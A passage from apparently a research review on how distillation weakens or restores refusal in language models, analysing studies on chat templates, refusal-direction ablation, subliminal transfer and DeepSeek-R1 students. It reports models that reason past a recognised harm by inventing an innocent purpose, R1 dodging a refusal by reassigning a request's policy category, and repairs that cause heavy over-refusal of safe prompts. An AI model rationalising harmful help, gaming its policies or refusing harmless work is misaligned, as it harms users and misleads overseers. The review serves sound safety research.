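The choice of training data makes the second possibility plausible. Removing the boundary replies also removed many examples of o1-mini engaging with sensitive prompts that deserved an answer, including multiple-choice questions, leaving mostly examples of refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that models trained to refuse harmful requests also learn to associate refusal with harmless wording in those requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that this tendency appears early in fine-tuning.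 Developers can counter it by training on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, but Zhang and colleagues' data contained none.

The controlled experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) comes closest to showing what simple refusals do. Kim and Kim made several versions of the responses in 256 safety examples, including one with only the refusal sentence, one with only the reasons for refusing, and one with both. They mixed each version with the same 1,024 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned pretrained models that had no earlier chat training. The Llama-3.1-8B model trained on bare refusals answered 48% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 71% for the one trained on reasons alone. Both answered 2% or 3% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. Across four harder safety tests, the model trained on bare refusals did slightly worse, with an average unsafe-response rate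 of 25%, compared with 20% for the other.

So a model can learn to refuse obvious harm equally well from either kind of response, but which harmless requests it refuses can depend heavily on the kind it learned from. Kim and Kim's models did best on harmless requests when the reasons named what was wrong with the particular request being refused. If the same holds for distillation, discarding all of a teacher's longer replies would remove some of the most useful evidence about its boundary. But Zhang and colleagues' simple refusals often included a brief reason, and their students already had safety training, so the effect may not be the same size for those students.

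The amount of refusal training also matters. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on a mix of general instructions and safety examples it had generated. As the share of safety examples rose from zero to 100%, the model became safer but less useful on general tasks. They thought it might have become less useful because most of the safe responses were short rejections. In their main experiment, 70% of the examples were general instructions, and ChatGPT's unsafe-response rate on the non-English MultiJail prompts fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. Zhang and colleagues' training set had no general instructions.

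*SafeSteer* (2026) describes a student that learned safety without over-refusing, even though its teacher refused almost all of 805 harmless instructions. Those instructions were ordinary, however, and a model can answer them normally while still refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Testing the simple-refusal students on XSTest's 250 safe prompts would have taken little effort and mostly settled whether they over-refuse.

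### Inherited flaws and forgetting

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the students amplified flaws in the teacher. Direct copying could explain only a minority of Gemma's and Qwen's unsafe answers. At a rate of 3.1%, o1-mini gave about 98 unsafe answers, while Gemma gave about 680 in the run shown above. Even if Gemma repeated all of o1-mini's failures, at least 85% of its unsafe answers were to prompts where o1-mini had not given one. For Qwen, the same calculation gives more than 60%. The students could still have generalised from a few bad replies in the training data, but the study doesn't test this. Doing so would require checking what kinds of request o1-mini had answered wrongly.

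The researchers consider forgetting the most important cause. A model trained on a narrow task can lose abilities it had before, and the students' mathematics scores did fall. But whatever lowered those scores was not enough to damage the students' refusals. Llama and Gemma both dropped by nearly eight points in mathematics, yet only Gemma became clearly less safe. Training on simple refusals left the mathematics scores about as low as training on all the replies did, while the unsafe-response rates fell sharply.

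The students may instead have lost their earlier safety training in particular. The evidence for this is somewhat better, because the models that started out safest generally got worse by the most. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training on three larger models. Llama-2-13B went from 3.2% to 11.6% and Gemma-3-12B from 4.8% to 11.6%, while Qwen3-14B, which started at 6.9%, rose by less than a point. Llama-3-8B, which had by far the worst starting rate of the six models, didn't change. We would expect this pattern if training on o1-mini's replies replaced each model's refusal behavior with a similar, weaker version. But six models aren't enough to establish the pattern, and a model with few unsafe answers has more room to get worse.

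The larger models also show that small size alone doesn't explain the losses. Zhang and colleagues point to differences between model families, since both Gemma models did badly. LoRA wasn't the cause either. When the researchers trained all of Gemma-2-2B's weights at a lower learning rate, its unsafe-response rate was 19.8%, almost the same as its average with LoRA. Varying the learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.0002 also didn't improve safety overall.

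### The same test with different replies

Copying safe replies doesn't always make these students less safe. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B on XSafety prompts in four languages, paired with safe responses from GPT-4o. They tested the models on MultiJail, counting both unsafe and invalid answers as failures. Llama's failure rate fell from 21.2% to 8.5%, and Qwen's from 21.7% to 17.1%.

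Zhang and colleagues' figures can be compared with Qin and colleagues' by counting Llama's invalid answers as failures. On that measure, Llama's failure rate was 22.7% before training, close to Qin and colleagues' starting point, but rose to an average of 26.6% afterwards. The two experiments used the same student, source of prompts and test, but got opposite results. The training settings and the number of languages also differed, but the opposite results make it more likely that the content of the teacher's replies was a large part of the problem.

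Qin and colleagues' results also weaken the case for general forgetting. Their Llama became much safer, but its accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 48.2% to 17.7%. Guessing would have scored about 25%, because each question has four options, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. It may have refused too often or lost the ability to answer in the required format. Qwen became safer on average, but its failure rate in Javanese rose from 19.7% to 35.9%.

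Qin and colleagues got better results without an outside teacher. In their self-distillation method, one copy of the model acts as the teacher. It is given each harmful request in both English and the target language, and is told to reason in English. The student copy is given only the target-language version and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities. Llama's failure rate fell to between 2% and 3%, and its knowledge score stayed within two points of the original. Qwen's failure rate fell to about 10%, with most of the remaining failures in Swahili, where it still had trouble writing a valid answer. The method extends a model's existing English refusals to other languages, so it can't add a safety boundary that the model lacks.

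## When distillation on harmless tasks weakens refusal

The students of o1-mini learned from replies to harmful requests, so some change in how they refused is unsurprising. Budathoki and colleagues left such requests out and distilled three small chat models on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions (one asks which percussion instruments are easy to learn). With the usual training format, all three models refused harmful requests less often than before.

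### The same instructions in two formats

The students had 2 or 3 billion parameters and had already been through safety training. Each learned from a teacher of 7 to 9 billion parameters in its own family (Llama, Gemma or Qwen). They were trained with LoRA for eight passes over about 11,400 Dolly examples.

The loss gave equal weight to Dolly's reference answer and the teacher's probabilities. Nothing in it rewarded either answering or refusing harmful requests.

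The researchers varied the template, which is the text that software wraps around a request before the model reads it. A chat template uses special markers to show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the model's reply should start. The non-chat template has no such markers. It announces that an instruction follows, puts the request under the heading "Instruction" and leaves space for an answer under "Response". Whatever the training format, the team tested every student with its chat template, because that is how people normally use these models. These are the unsafe-response rates:

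| Student | Test set | Before | Distilled, non-chat | Distilled, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama, 3 billion | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

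The chat template weakened refusal more in every row, and on two other test sets, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. The size of the effect varied widely by test. Gemma's rate more than tripled on SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of unsafe request, but rose only from 0% to 4% on AdvBench. A developer who ran only AdvBench would have seen a student that still refused almost everything. The judges may account for part of this difference, since SORRY-Bench's judge measures compliance, while Llama Guard, which scored AdvBench, flags harmful content.

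Much of the loss would probably have happened without a teacher. When the researchers fine-tuned the same students on Dolly's reference answers alone, again with the chat template, Gemma reached 53.2% on SORRY-Bench and Qwen 31.9% on HarmBench, both slightly worse than after distillation. But on HarmBench, Llama reached 39.8% after distillation and 22.5% after fine-tuning, and Gemma reached 19.6% and 13.3%, so the teacher's probabilities may have added to the harm in those two cases. Fine-tuning with the chat template also raised the 9-billion-parameter Gemma from 12.1% to 46.4% on SORRY-Bench, so small size doesn't explain the loss.

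That last figure raises the question of how safe the teachers were before distillation. Budathoki and colleagues describe them as fine-tuned models, and the Llama teacher has almost the same usefulness score (30.4) as an 8-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned with the chat template (30.3). If Gemma's teacher was trained the same way, it may have already complied with nearly half of SORRY-Bench. Only Qwen's teacher has a published safety score after fine-tuning, 38.8% on SORRY-Bench. Its chat-distilled student scored 41.0%, which was nearly five points worse than the student's score before distillation but only about two points worse than the teacher's.

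### Whose template does the damage

To find out whether the teacher's or the student's template mattered, the researchers gave the two models different ones:

| Student's template | Teacher's template | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-chat | Non-chat | 27.4% | 29.8% | 19.2% | 14.3% |
| Non-chat | Chat | 26.4% | 11.4% | 16.9% | 12.5% |
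| Chat | Non-chat | 28.3% | 13.4% | 18.3% | 12.8% |
| Chat | Chat | 30.9% | 39.8% | 51.4% | 19.6% |

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main cause. Their evidence is that using a chat template only for the student left both models one or two points above their starting rates, while using one only for the teacher left them within a point of those rates. These differences are tiny next to the 35 points Gemma lost when teacher and student both used the chat template.

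Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate rose sharply only when both the teacher and the student used the chat template, so the student's template alone doesn't explain the rise. Switching the student to the chat template raised the rate by 34 points when the teacher also used it, but lowered the rate by about a point when the teacher used the non-chat template. Switching the teacher had nearly the same effect, with a rise of 33 points when the student used the chat template and a drop of two points when it used the non-chat one.

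One possible reason is that mismatched templates made the distillation less effective. The teacher's probabilities would have been for text in a different format from the student's, so the student may have learned less from Dolly and lost less of its earlier training. We could test this with usefulness scores for the mismatched students, but the researchers report only their safety scores.

Llama's 29.8% on HarmBench, with the non-chat template for both teacher and student, also looks odd. The rate fell to 11.4% when only the teacher's template changed, and to 12.6% when the researchers used a different distillation loss. It was 23.1% when half the training examples used the chat template, but by the researchers' explanation it should have been higher than with none. An unusual training run could explain the 29.8%, and the researchers mention no repeat runs for HarmBench. The figure matters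 because they use it to argue that weaker instruction-following isn't the only reason the non-chat students are safer.

### Losses that the chat-format test missed

The non-chat students look much safer in these tables, but the tests used a format in which they hadn't trained. Budathoki and colleagues also ran SORRY-Bench with the non-chat template, and the picture changed:

| Student | Training | Tested in chat format | Tested in non-chat format |
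|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Before distillation | 26.7% | 35.2% |
| Llama | Non-chat | 27.4% | 50.6% |
| Llama | Chat | 30.9% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | Before distillation | 16.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemma | Non-chat | 19.2% | 41.0% |
| Gemma | Chat | 51.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen | Before distillation | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Qwen | Non-chat | 34.9% | 57.7% |
| Qwen | Chat | 41.0% | 54.1% |

In the format they had trained in, the non-chat students complied with the unsafe instructions more often after distillation, by 13 to 21 percentage points. On HarmBench, Gemma's compliance rate rose by 17 points and Qwen's by about five, while Llama's fell by two. Non-chat training therefore kept most of the loss out of the chat format but didn't prevent it. Chat training was worse because its effects appeared in both formats.

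When safety is the main concern, the researchers suggest training with the non-chat template and deploying with the chat template. That could work for a company that runs the model on its own servers and controls how requests are formatted. It would do little for a model with downloadable weights, since anyone can run it without the chat template.

### What changed inside the students

The team also looked for the loss in the students' internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes as it reads a prompt. Earlier research had found a "refusal direction" in chat models, a single direction in these activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts and that affects whether the model refuses. If $\bar h_{\text{harm}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{safe}}$ are a layer's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, the direction is

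$$r = \frac{\bar h_{\text{harm}} - \bar h_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{harm}} - \bar h_{\text{safe}} \rVert}$$

Budathoki and colleagues compared each student's direction before and after distillation by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. They also measured how far apart the two averages lie along the direction. Because $r$ points from one average to the other, this "projection gap" is simply the distance between them:

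$$(\bar h_{\text{harm}} - \bar h_{\text{safe}}) \cdot r = \lVert \bar h_{\text{harm}} - \bar h_{\text{safe}} \rVert$$

| Student | Similarity, non-chat | Similarity, chat | Gap before | Gap, non-chat | Gap, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.99 | 0.53 | 368.8 | 355.8 | 175.6 |
| Llama | 0.97 | 0.75 | 20.4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Qwen | 0.99 | 0.54 | 118.5 | 110.7 | 83.2 |

Chat-template distillation clearly changed more inside the students, but it's less clear that the change concerns refusal. The harmless prompts in this measurement came from Dolly, the dataset the students had just trained on, and the researchers measured activations in the chat format. Eight passes over Dolly in that format could shift the average activation on harmless prompts, and so turn the direction, even if a student represented harmful prompts exactly as before. Using harmless prompts from another dataset would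 have avoided this problem.

Refusals could also weaken while the direction stayed intact. After non-chat distillation, Llama's direction had a similarity of 0.97 and its gap had grown slightly, yet its HarmBench rate had more than doubled, if the odd 29.8% figure is right.

A small experiment on 40 harmful prompts gives more direct evidence that the direction matters. When the researchers removed it from the chat-distilled students, the unsafe-response rate rose from 25% to 62.5% for Gemma and from 20% to 55% for Qwen, so refusal in those students still depended on it. Llama's rate fell, but only because many of its answers became repetitive or irrelevant. Adding the original model's direction to the non-chat students reduced the rate to 5% for Llama and to zero for Gemma and Qwen. But the natural test of the researchers' explanation would be to restore the direction in the chat students,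 which had lost the most, and check that they still answered harmless requests.

In experiments on five Llama and Qwen models, Ponkshe et al. (2026, *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*) found that safety is entangled with a model's general learning and doesn't occupy directions of its own. A developer who monitored one direction during distillation could therefore miss part of the loss of safety, or mistake ordinary learning for it.

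### What the students gained

Budathoki and colleagues measured usefulness with ROUGE-L, which scores an answer by how much of its wording appears in the same order in a reference answer. By this measure, the students did become more useful. Averaged over four instruction sets, Llama's score rose from 19.8 to 24.8 with the non-chat template and to 29.0 with the chat template. Gemma's rose from 22.4 to 23.6 and 30.2, respectively, and Qwen's from 22.5 to 24.0 and 29.0. The chat template, which reduced safety the most, also produced the largest gains.

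It's doubtful that these gains in ROUGE-L reflect much improvement in ability. Before any fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 20.2, barely more than the 3-billion-parameter one, even though it is clearly more capable. ROUGE-L seems to have given higher scores to answers written in the style of the references, which training on Dolly teaches directly. Distillation may therefore have weakened the students' refusals while only changing the style of their other answers.

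Developers who want those gains can avoid some of the weakening of refusal. With half the examples in each format, Gemma kept about 90% of the chat template's extra usefulness, and its SORRY-Bench rate was 38.9% instead of 51.4%. Changing the training loss also helped. The standard KL divergence penalises a student for giving too little probability to outputs that are likely under its teacher, while the reverse version penalises it for giving too much to outputs that are unlikely under its teacher. With the chat template and the reverse version, Llama's HarmBench rate was 26.6% instead of 39.8% and Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate was 41.3% instead of 51.4%, and neither student was less useful. Budathoki and colleagues present these runs as a check that the template effect persists, which it does, but of the improvements in the study, this one also gives up the least usefulness.

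### Text or probabilities

*To Distill or Not to Distill*, an anonymous submission to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, found that distillation can make a model less safe whether the student learns from the teacher's probabilities (logit-based) or only from its text (black-box). According to Zhang and colleagues, who discuss the submission as concurrent work, logit-based distillation does more harm. One might expect it to preserve more of the teacher's safety boundary, since the probabilities contain more information about the teacher than text does. Zhang and colleagues give the difference as "+50% compared to black box", without saying whether that means half as much again or 50 percentage points. The submission attributes the damage to students becoming less certain about individual tokens during safety tests, and to unexpected drift in meaning.

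*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) made a similar comparison using a teacher with deliberately planted faults. It reports that students showed the unwanted behaviour somewhat more often after learning from the teacher's 128 most likely tokens than after learning from its text. The largest increase in any setting was 4.2%.

The teacher's probabilities may just transmit more of whatever it does on the training prompts, so these results needn't mean that probabilities are bad for safety. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that students picked up more of a faulty teacher's fault when the teacher's outputs were given more weight. On harmless prompts, the teacher almost never has reason to refuse, so its probabilities contain little information about where its safety boundary lies. When the prompts are harmful and the teacher refuses them, probabilities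 can work well, as they did in Qin and colleagues' self-distillation across languages.

*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) proposes a way to repair a model that has lost its refusals. The student has two teachers, and the source of each prompt determines which one it learns from. On harmful prompts, it learns to match the probabilities of the model from before it lost its refusals, whose tendency to refuse largely holds across templates. On ordinary tasks, it learns to match a model with the newer skills so that it keeps them. A developer distilling on a dataset like Dolly could do the same from the start by adding harmful prompts and a teacher that still refuses them.

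### A medical model less safe than its teacher

It's hard to tell from the template study how far the students were copying their teachers' failures. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, compared teacher and student on individual prompts. They collected answers to 25,000 ordinary medical questions from Meditron-7B, a medical chat model, and used them to train Llama-3 8B. The student was slightly larger than the teacher, so nothing was compressed. They then gave 50 harmful medical requests to the teacher, the student and a Llama without this training, and used Llama Guard to judge the responses.

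The student gave unsafe answers to 43 of the 50, compared with 33 for the teacher and 23 for the model it started from.

The teacher and student received the same verdict on 40 prompts and different verdicts on ten. Since the student gave exactly ten more unsafe answers than the teacher, it must have been the unsafe one in all ten disagreements. It therefore also failed on every prompt where the teacher failed. Even with a sample this small, ten disagreements in the same direction are unlikely to be chance. The untrained Llama had agreed with the teacher on only 34 prompts, so training brought the student's pattern of failures closer to the teacher's while making it less safe overall.

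It isn't clear that the student learned those failures from the teacher, though. By a standard measure of similarity in meaning, training made its answers to harmless medical questions less like the teacher's, with the score falling from 0.50 for the untrained Llama to 0.42 for the student. Fine-tuning on thousands of questions that all received an answer may have been enough to weaken its refusals, whoever wrote the answers. The student also had few refusals to lose, since the untrained Llama gave a substantive answer to 78% of the harmful requests.

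The teacher's 66% unsafe rate is also hard to interpret. Jahan and Sun report that the teacher gave a substantive answer to only seven of the harmful requests (14%), but they count 33 of its answers as unsafe. At least 26 answers must therefore have counted as both declining to help and unsafe. Some of the teacher's published replies discuss a dangerous act while warning against it, and these could plausibly fall into both groups.

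A larger test gave the same ranking with smaller gaps. On 5,000 harmful prompts, which a language model produced by rewording a set of original requests, the student's rate was 65.3%, the teacher's 48.9% and the untrained Llama's 47.7%. The student still did worse than both, but the 20-point gap between the teacher and the untrained model shrank to 1.2 points.

### Weakened refusal passed on through unrelated answers

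A teacher with weakened refusals can also pass that weakness to a student through answers that have nothing to do with harm. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher's loss of refusal passes to the student this way.

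They took two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and weakened each one's refusal direction by five different amounts. Each version answered the same harmless prompts, drawn from a set of 1,000, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on the answers. A control student trained on answers from the unweakened model. This is self-distillation, so neither a smaller model nor a new family can explain the results. The researchers then tested everything on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench. The table leaves out the mildest weakening, which hardly affected the teachers:

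| Weakening of the teacher | Llama teacher | Llama student | Qwen teacher | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Slight | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| Moderate | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| Strong | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| Strongest | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

König and colleagues express the transfer as the student's extra unsafe answers divided by the teacher's:

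$$\tau = \frac{S_{\text{weakened}} - S_{\text{control}}}{T_{\text{weakened}} - T_{\text{normal}}}$$

For the most heavily weakened Qwen teacher, this is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61, so the student took on about three-fifths of the teacher's damage without being trained on any harmful requests. For Llama it is 0.32. Qwen's students got steadily worse as their teachers did, whereas Llama's stayed near the control until the teacher had lost almost all its refusals. With 100 prompts per test, small differences mean little, but the large ones are well outside the margin of error. The Qwen student's 60% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 69%, against 3% to 13% for the control.

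"Subliminal" may be too strong a word for this transfer. The researchers discarded repetitive and failed answers, but a teacher with weakened refusals could also give fewer warnings or decline fewer harmless requests, and a student could learn those habits by ordinary imitation. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't test a change of the same size in a random direction in the teacher, which would show whether the effect depends on refusal. Earlier work suggests that this kind of transfer may fail when teacher and student come from different base models, so the ratios may not apply to distillation across model families.

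Training the control students on the normal model's own answers added only one or two unsafe responses in 100, so harmless prompts don't always do much damage. Dolly's answers came from elsewhere and were written in a different style, and Budathoki and colleagues trained on over ten times as many examples for more passes. Either difference could explain the larger safety losses with Dolly. Training each student on its own answers to Dolly's prompts would help to separate the two explanations.

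Similar transfer occurs in agents, models that act by calling software tools. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that students picked up unsafe habits even after filtering of the training data. The rate of unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting, and in another it was 20.0 points higher than in a control with the same data format. Tests of general ability did not reveal the problem. The student scored 65.7% on a broad knowledge test, against 68.4% for the baseline, and 73.2% on school mathematics, against 70.4%. The size of the effect varied widely between training runs.

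## Reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Like the students trained on Dolly, these models were distilled to improve their capabilities rather than their safety. They are Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

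### What R1 had to pass on

DeepSeek fine-tuned the students on about 800,000 text examples, so this was response-based distillation. The students learned to write out their reasoning as R1 does, which made them much better at mathematics and coding.

R1 was a weak model to learn refusal from. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that it never had extensive safety training. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), rates its safety as moderate, similar to a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and better when a separate risk-control system is added. But when researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts from HarmBench, all 50 succeeded.

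The students also differed in how much refusal behaviour they could lose in distillation. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) lists the model each student started from. Five started from pretrained models without chat training, two of which specialised in mathematics. Only the 70-billion-parameter student started from a finished chat model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, so only its before-and-after comparison can show a loss of earlier safety training.

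### The 70-billion-parameter student in English

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, tested that student, its starting model and R1 itself. AIR-Bench, their largest test, has harmful prompts based on government regulations and company policies. Three others cover help with cyberattacks, malicious use of a tool that runs code, and simulated conversations in which the model is told to trick someone by phishing. They also tried jailbreaks and prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that the model is asked to process. These are the unsafe-response rates (for prompt injection, the share of attacks that worked):

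| Test | Items | Llama 3.3 (starting model) | Distilled 70B (student) | R1 (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 5,694 | 47.1% | 54.0% | 48.4% |
| Cyberattacks | 377 | 72.9% | 77.7% | 92.6% |
| Running malicious code | 500 | 29.6% | 56.8% | 50.4% |
| Phishing conversations | 200 | 96.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreaks | 810 | 82.1% | 74.6% | 73.9% |
| Prompt injection | 251 | 25.1% | 39.0% | 40.2% |

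The student was less safe after distillation on five of the six tests. It worsened most on malicious code, by 27 points. It worsened only slightly on AIR-Bench, but the change was well outside the margin of error. The five-point change on cyberattacks could be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues write that distillation reduced safety in every test, but in their jailbreak results the student improved by more than seven points.

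Compared with R1, however, the student was 15 points safer on cyberattacks, about six points less safe on AIR-Bench and malicious code, and nearly level on the rest. The student kept most of its teacher's safety, but both did badly compared with OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model with more safety training. O3-mini had an unsafe-response rate of 29.9% on AIR-Bench and 19.1% on cyberattacks.

On jailbreaks and prompt injection, the student's rate moved from Llama's almost all the way to R1's, as expected if it had copied R1's behaviour. But in two AIR-Bench categories, the student ended up further from Llama than R1 was. On security risks, Llama gave unsafe answers to 29% of prompts, R1 to 50% and the student to 64%. On hate and toxicity, the student was safer than both, at 27% against Llama's 38% and R1's 31%. Something besides imitation must have affected these results, perhaps a general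 weakening of Llama's refusals on technical requests. Comparing the student's answers with R1's prompt by prompt would help to settle this, but Zhou and colleagues report only rates.

Over-refusal hardly changed. Llama fully refused 2.4% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, R1 3.2% and the student 4.4%, which is five more prompts than Llama.

The rates also don't measure how harmful each unsafe answer was. On AIR-Bench prompts that both Llama and the student answered unsafely, two models trained to judge helpfulness gave the student's answers higher scores. In the phishing conversations, the student averaged 1.96 out of 5 for persuasion and related skills, while Llama averaged 1.61. The student's better reasoning seems to have made its unsafe answers more useful to an attacker.

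### Recognising risk and refusing in Chinese

A team at the telecoms company China Unicom tested all six students on CHiSafetyBench in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model can identify risky content, and open questions to test whether it declines to answer. The published percentages are consistent with 1,567 multiple-choice questions and 463 open ones.

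The researchers compared each student with a chat model of the same family and size, which they describe as its starting model:

| Model | Risk recognised: chat model | Risk recognised: student | Refused: chat model | Refused: student | Harmful reply: chat model | Harmful reply: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 51.5% | 54.4% | 59.0% | 59.0% | 15.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 70.0% | 66.5% | 64.1% | 60.5% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
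| Llama, 8 billion | 69.2% | 76.5% | 60.7% | 59.4% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 91.6% | 81.9% | 63.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 87.7% | 82.1% | 63.7% | 62.9% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 87.4% | 82.6% | 52.5% | 55.1% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

On average, recognition fell by 2.2 points and refusal by 1.3. Harmful replies also fell, from 5.6% to 3.1%. Refusals and harmful replies can both fall because more than a third of the replies were neither.

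Zhang, Lei and colleagues attribute these changes to distillation, but only the bottom row compares the same model before and after distillation. The other five students weren't trained starting from the chat models beside them in the table, so those rows can't show what distillation removed. They can still help a developer choose between an R1 student and an ordinary chat model.

In the bottom row, recognition fell by nearly five points, too much to be chance. Refusal rose slightly and harmful replies halved, from 32 to 16, although the same student had become less safe on most of the English tests. The researchers suggest that Llama had seen little Chinese before and that the distillation data improved its grasp of the questions. That would explain the better refusals but not the worse recognition. The results also varied by topic. On questions about discrimination, the student's recognition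 fell from 76.5% to 62.2% and its refusal rate from 25.9% to 19.8%. On questions that violate the benchmark's social values, its refusal rate rose from 72.2% to 81.2%.

R1's own scores, calculated from the averages with and without it, are about 71% for recognition, 68% for refusal and 0.7% for harmful replies. It refused more often than any of its students, although four of them were better at recognising risk. R1 also refused more often than any of the chat models on this test, so whether a student's teacher or its starting model sets the higher standard can depend on the language and the test.

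### Reasoning past a recognised harm

A model may recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, studied nine reasoning models, including the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 8-billion-parameter Llama students of R1. The models often identified a request as harmful in their reasoning, then assumed an innocent purpose that the user had never mentioned, such as professional security testing or writing fiction, and answered.

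On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, the reasoning models gave unsafe responses about 60% to 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for Yong and Bach's baseline models. The judge counted even vague guidance as unsafe, so the rates would be lower under a stricter definition of harm. Between 20% and 60% of the unsafe answers followed reasoning of this kind, so it doesn't explain many of the failures.

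In more than 85% of those cases, the model's reasoning had correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal. When asked whether each StrongREJECT request was safe, three of the models, including the Llama student, answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. These answers are weaker evidence of recognition than the reasoning, because every request in the set is harmful and a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

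Yong and Bach examined the activations of s1.1-7B, a Qwen chat model trained on 1,000 science and mathematics examples. They found one direction that tracks compliance and another that tracks the perceived harmfulness of the request. In 102 hand-checked cases, a sentence from the model that assumed the request had an innocent purpose raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9. When they made the model rewrite the sentence without that assumption, the scores barely moved (−0.2 for compliance and 0.1 for harmfulness).

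They then tried to reverse the effect. If $v$ is the harmfulness direction and $h$ the model's activation after the excuse, they replaced $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

As $\alpha$ increased, the model refused more often, even though its reasoning still contained the excuse. This is fairly strong evidence that, at least in s1.1-7B, the excuse leads to the harmful answer by making the request seem less harmful.

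The source of the habit is less certain. Yong and Bach found none of the usual excuses in the training data of s1.1, so that model can't have copied them from there. The models distilled from R1 might have learned the habit from their training data, which included 800,000 of R1's outputs. R1 itself sometimes notes that a request looks illegal, considers legitimate reasons for it and then helps.

The reasoning can also contain harmful material when the model's final answer is a refusal. For the 70-billion-parameter student, Zhou and colleagues judged the reasoning unsafe on 59.6% of AIR-Bench prompts and the final answer unsafe on 54.0%. Anyone who can read the reasoning can see that material, so a test that scores only final answers understates the risk.

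### Repairs and their cost in harmless requests

Several teams have tried to restore refusal in the distilled models by fine-tuning them on examples of safe reasoning. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, had R1 write the examples. At first they gave it detailed safety policies, but it sometimes avoided refusing by assigning a harmful request to a less restricted category. They switched to clearly harmful prompts and a plain instruction to refuse when the risk was apparent. After discarding replies that weren't refusals, they had 15,000 examples, 5,000 of them with jailbreak prompts, and trained five of the distilled models for one pass through the data.

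Refusal of harmful requests improved greatly, but the researchers also ran XSTest, which shows what happened to harmless ones. The table gives the share of its unsafe and safe prompts that each student answered in full. The last two columns subtract the unsafe share from the safe share, so a larger number means that the student separates the two kinds of prompt better:

| Student | Unsafe answered: before | Unsafe answered: after | Safe answered: before | Safe answered: after | Difference: before | Difference: after |
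|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 52.5% | 9.5% | 78.4% | 18.4% | 25.9 | 8.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 54.5% | 1.5% | 90.0% | 9.6% | 35.5 | 8.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 66.0% | 10.5% | 90.8% | 56.8% | 24.8 | 46.3 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 68.5% | 9.0% | 94.0% | 74.8% | 25.5 | 65.8 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 69.0% | 15.5% | 94.0% | 79.2% | 25.0 | 63.7 |

Over-refusal rose sharply in the 7-billion-parameter student, which answered fewer than one in ten safe prompts after the repair, although Zhang, Zeng and colleagues describe the increase in over-refusal as slight. The two smallest students mostly learned to refuse anything that sounded dangerous, and became worse at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. The three larger students became much better at this, though even the best stopped answering about 15% of the safe prompts.

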